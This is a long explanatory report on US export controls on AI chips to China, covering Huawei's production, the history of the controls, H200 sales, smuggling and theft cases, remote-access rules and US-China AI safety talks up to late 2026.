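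*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry now wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. It is unclear how much of the investment is public money, and the target may count calculations differently from the earlier figures.

In May 2024 China's government-backed Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised another $47.5 billion. Blaugher and colleagues estimate that spending all of it would bring state-led investment in the chip industry since 2014 to nearly $200 billion.

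### The failing grade for chips in late 2026

Huawei now makes AI chips in large numbers, and Chinese companies run important services on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Huawei's manufacturing at the 5 to 7 nanometre generation, below the 10 nanometre threshold in *Grading Day*. The state-owned manufacturer SMIC had already made a 7 nanometre phone chip for Huawei by pushing older machines to their limits, with a significant loss of efficiency. Chen wrote that China "struggles" with such chips, and that description is still accurate.

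The best evidence on quantity comes from two Epoch studies. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They worked out its computing power in steps:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and from this how much electricity the computers inside could use. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
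2. They used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips were probably inside. Three of the buildings were already running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
3. They converted these into the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the highest figure would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

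Horinger is only one site, but Huawei's total production is also low. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100. By Epoch's figures, the older 910C has more computing power than the 950, perhaps because Huawei designed the 950 for the less precise arithmetic that AI models increasingly use. In total, Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. It is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data.

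Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make. Shilov reported in September that Huawei had put off the international launch of its AI chips for this reason (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

The chips work well enough for a big commercial service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported in December that DeepSeek was handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the typical wait for an answer to start was 277 milliseconds. That is very fast for such long requests, but DeepSeek already had 97.2 percent of the text in storage from earlier work, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), so the chips had to process fewer than 3,000 new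 tokens in an average request.

DeepSeek's figures are for inference (running a finished model). Training a new model is harder to move to unfamiliar chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

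Huawei's chips could help with training even if nobody trains a leading model on them. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, told Science and Technology Daily that companies could move their everyday services to Chinese chips and keep their most powerful processors for developing new models. China would then get more out of the foreign chips it already has without waiting for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia.

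## Late 2024 to 2026: US chip controls, Chinese progress and the prospects for cooperation

In *The AI Lockout*, Chen expected the American controls to hurt China more as its stock of Nvidia chips aged. Less than two years later, in December 2024, The Wire China published *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*, which reported that Chinese companies were doing surprisingly well. The article came out in the same week as another round of controls. Experts told the magazine that China's leading models were on a par with American ones, and some believed that Chinese companies could pull ahead.

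Semafor summarised the magazine's reasons as a big stockpile of chips, many talented engineers, brutal competition at home and very cheap energy. American controls don't affect the last three, but the stockpiled chips become more outdated each year. The Wall Street Journal, which Semafor quoted in the same item, expected the gap to widen as Chinese companies went without the best chips.

Two years on, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. No Chinese company has overtaken the leaders, so the magazine's boldest experts have been wrong so far. But China has stayed close with far less computing power. A follower probably needs less, because it can copy methods the leaders found by expensive trial and error.

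In April 2026, The Wire China's newsletter *The Case of Super Micro’s Missing Nvidia’s* (2026) introduced an op-ed by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model seemed to give the United States a large lead in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, but Yang and Zhang didn't expect the lead to last long.

### How Washington built the controls

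Chen and Noah Berman's *Walling Off China* is a history of the controls, told mostly by people who worked on them. It begins in 2019, when the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts a company off from American technology unless the seller has a licence. Suppliers easily got round it. Gregory Allen of CSIS said they argued that their goods weren't American exports because the goods had never been shipped from the United States.

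In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made anywhere with American technology or equipment. This let it restrict TSMC's sales to Huawei, although TSMC's chips neither came from the United States nor passed through it. The administration also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines.

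Meanwhile, researchers outside the government were working out other uses for the rule. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report in 2021. Scholars at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed controlling the flow of chips and the machines that make them. Several of these people, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, then joined the Biden administration and turned their proposals into policy. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of that policy.

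President Biden approved the controls by early 2022 but told his staff to keep them narrow. Two things then made officials hurry. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official said that the controls weren't a response to the missile launches, but that the launches created an "enabling environment" for them. In September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", and the controls followed on 7 October.

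American controls would achieve little if China could buy the same machines elsewhere. Japan and the Netherlands had hesitated for months, and Washington went ahead without them. In January 2023 Sullivan received officials from both countries and gave them three arrows stitched onto white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. Both countries agreed by the end of the month to follow the American lead, though their rules stayed looser. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo said Japan agreed because its government could accept lost profits but not a conflict with the United States.

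The October 2023 revision banned the A800 and H800 and extended the rules to Chinese companies' overseas facilities. American makers of chipmaking equipment fared better than Nvidia. They had persuaded many officials that narrowly targeted rules would be enough, and they kept selling heavily to China. A former Commerce official said Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and so had less influence over where it went. Nvidia's sales in China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but their share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent.

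The December 2024 rules limited China's access to high-bandwidth memory. The Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, a month later, in its last days. The rule was meant to stop China from getting the chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and in May 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

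That August, the administration lifted its recent ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Officials hadn't written the deal into any regulation when Chen and Berman's article appeared. An unnamed official defended the deal by pointing out that Biden had never controlled the H20. Biden officials replied that they would have done so eventually.

Former officials told Chen and Berman that the policy had changed partly because the people who understood it had left. The White House had closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, and BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff working on export policy and licences. Some of these sources had lost influence or jobs, which gave them a motive to call their successors incompetent. But the closure of the directorate is a matter of record, and later events support their complaint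 about delay. Most of the diffusion rule was not formally withdrawn until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes 18 months of confusion about which parts still applied.

### Military or economic aims

Sullivan told the magazine that the most advanced AI would bring military and intelligence advantages, and that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, argued against the H20 deal. She said China wants to make its own advanced AI chips but can't yet make enough, so American chips give it "a bridge" until it can.

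Nvidia rejected nearly all of this. Its spokesperson said the controls had cost Americans billions in tax revenue and "enriched Huawei", and that commercial chips were no more of a threat than airliners or pickup trucks. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, disagreed with less. He wanted to stop smuggling into China but thought the diffusion rule restricted legitimate sales to the rest of the world. He also criticised Biden's officials for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Huawei still can't meet demand at home, so their assumption has held for longer than he expected.

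Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, called the military justification for the controls "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". In his view, the Chinese army will use AI whether or not China can buy the H20, and the controls are really aimed at ordinary business and consumer uses.

Ball is probably right that a ban on mass sales does little to keep an army from getting the chips it needs for a particular weapon. But Sullivan worried more broadly about what a country could do with the best models, which a civilian company may well build. The two men could agree on what the controls do and still disagree about whether slowing China's whole AI industry counts as a military aim.

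The Trump administration made the question harder to avoid by bargaining with export controls. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip-design software to China after China suspended exports of rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July when China agreed to resume some sales. Matt Axelrod, who led enforcement of export controls under Biden, pointed out that the United States had always denied using them for economic leverage. Allies that gave up sales on security grounds now have some reason to doubt that the controls are about security.

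In August 2025 Trump suggested that he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its B300 chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Lennart Heim pointed out that even at half strength it would outperform the H100, which Washington had banned from sale to China since 2022. A company that wanted the power of 1,000 full B300s could also buy 2,000 half-strength ones. It would pay for more chips, wiring and electricity, but electricity is cheap in China. Khan said that selling an unlimited number would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

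His argument depends on the supply of chips being "unlimited". A government that caps both the number of chips and their strength can restrict total computing power, provided it can count the chips sold and stop others from getting through.

### Chip sales up to December 2026

Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

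In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had so far reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Trump had said after a meeting with Xi that the Chinese "chose not to" buy them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* attributes the choice to the Chinese authorities, who no longer consider American chip companies reliable partners and wouldn't let Chinese firms depend on them again.

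In August Beijing let in the first H200 chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, and decided on imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Neither side of the American debate quite expected Beijing's response. Tobin feared that China would use the chips it was offered as a bridge, but Beijing kept most of its companies from buying them for months, presumably to protect the market for Chinese chips. Nvidia hoped that sales would keep China attached to American technology, but Beijing's caution suggests that it's too late for that. Charles Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to build its own AI because they deepen the dependence that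 motivates it. That may be true, but Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips before the controls began.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia still had American approval but left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement.

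Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Smuggling, theft and rented chips

Chen wrote two articles about smuggling in the spring of 2026. The first, in March, covered an operation run through North Carolina. The second, The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), covered the much larger Super Micro case. In March prosecutors had charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other people with sending servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian company (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026).

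The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of hardware. According to the prosecutors, the smugglers used a hair dryer to loosen the labels on boxes of real servers, moved the labels to boxes of dummies and sent the dummies to a front company. The real servers went to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The front company accounted for 5 percent of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, so Chen had good reason to ask how much Super Micro should have noticed.

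If the charges are true, this one scheme was worth about as much as all the licensed chips Nvidia reported selling to China in its latest quarter. They would also contradict Huang's earlier statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nobody can work out the total amount of smuggling from cases like this, because they cover only the schemes prosecutors have found.

*The Moonlighter*, from February 2026, is about stolen designs. While Ding Linwei was in Beijing pitching his start-up to investors, an intern tapped Ding's ID card at Google's offices in California so that he seemed to be at work. A jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government.

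On 20 August the court acquitted Ding of the espionage counts, The Wire China reported in a follow-up, but his convictions for theft still stand. In June the judge, Vince Chhabria, had refused him a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved the intent required for espionage. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). The case is therefore better evidence of an ambitious engineer stealing from his employer than of a Chinese state operation.

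Chinese companies can also rent computing power. Chen described this gap in the controls in March 2023, after the Financial Times reported that iFlytek and SenseTime, both on the Entity List, were renting A100s in data centres outside China. The controls didn't forbid this. Heim thought renting had an advantage for Washington. "Once you've sold a chip, it's gone," he told Chen, but a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time.

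BIS took more than three and a half years to close the gap, with a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

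The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users. Many in Congress want further controls. The House has passed its own bill on remote access, and senators have proposed to track chips and let Congress review licences for sales to China.

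### Talks on AI safety

Chen and Berman don't discuss cooperation on AI safety in *Walling Off China*, and Chen doesn't seem to have written about it elsewhere. His colleague Rachel Cheung (2023) reported in *The Race to Regulate* that Beijing was eager for international cooperation and compared AI to a Pandora's box that could threaten humanity's existence. Britain had invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, despite objections at home and from allies. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told her that the summit would be "a test case" of whether China would engage constructively.

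China sent a vice-minister. Shortly afterwards, The Wire China's *What Role for China in Global AI Governance* (2023) predicted that the next six months would be crucial. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the talks achieved little. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The talks have become more regular under Trump. The two governments met again in September 2026, for what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called their first AI dialogue. They then agreed to hold more talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater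 Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers much more than the 2024 nuclear one but is vaguer, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is still involved in the decision.

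None of the announced measures limits what either country may build, and the two sides still disagree about chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the new American curbs as a test of the truce. But the meeting was friendly even though BIS issued its rule on the day Trump left for Asia. An incident channel needs little trust, because each side has its own reasons to want a warning.

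Efforts to maintain good relations with China may weaken the export controls more than the controls harm relations. When Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024. But if Trump was right, the delay is an example of what former officials had described to Chen and Berman a year earlier, when export controls had become a lower priority than trade talks.
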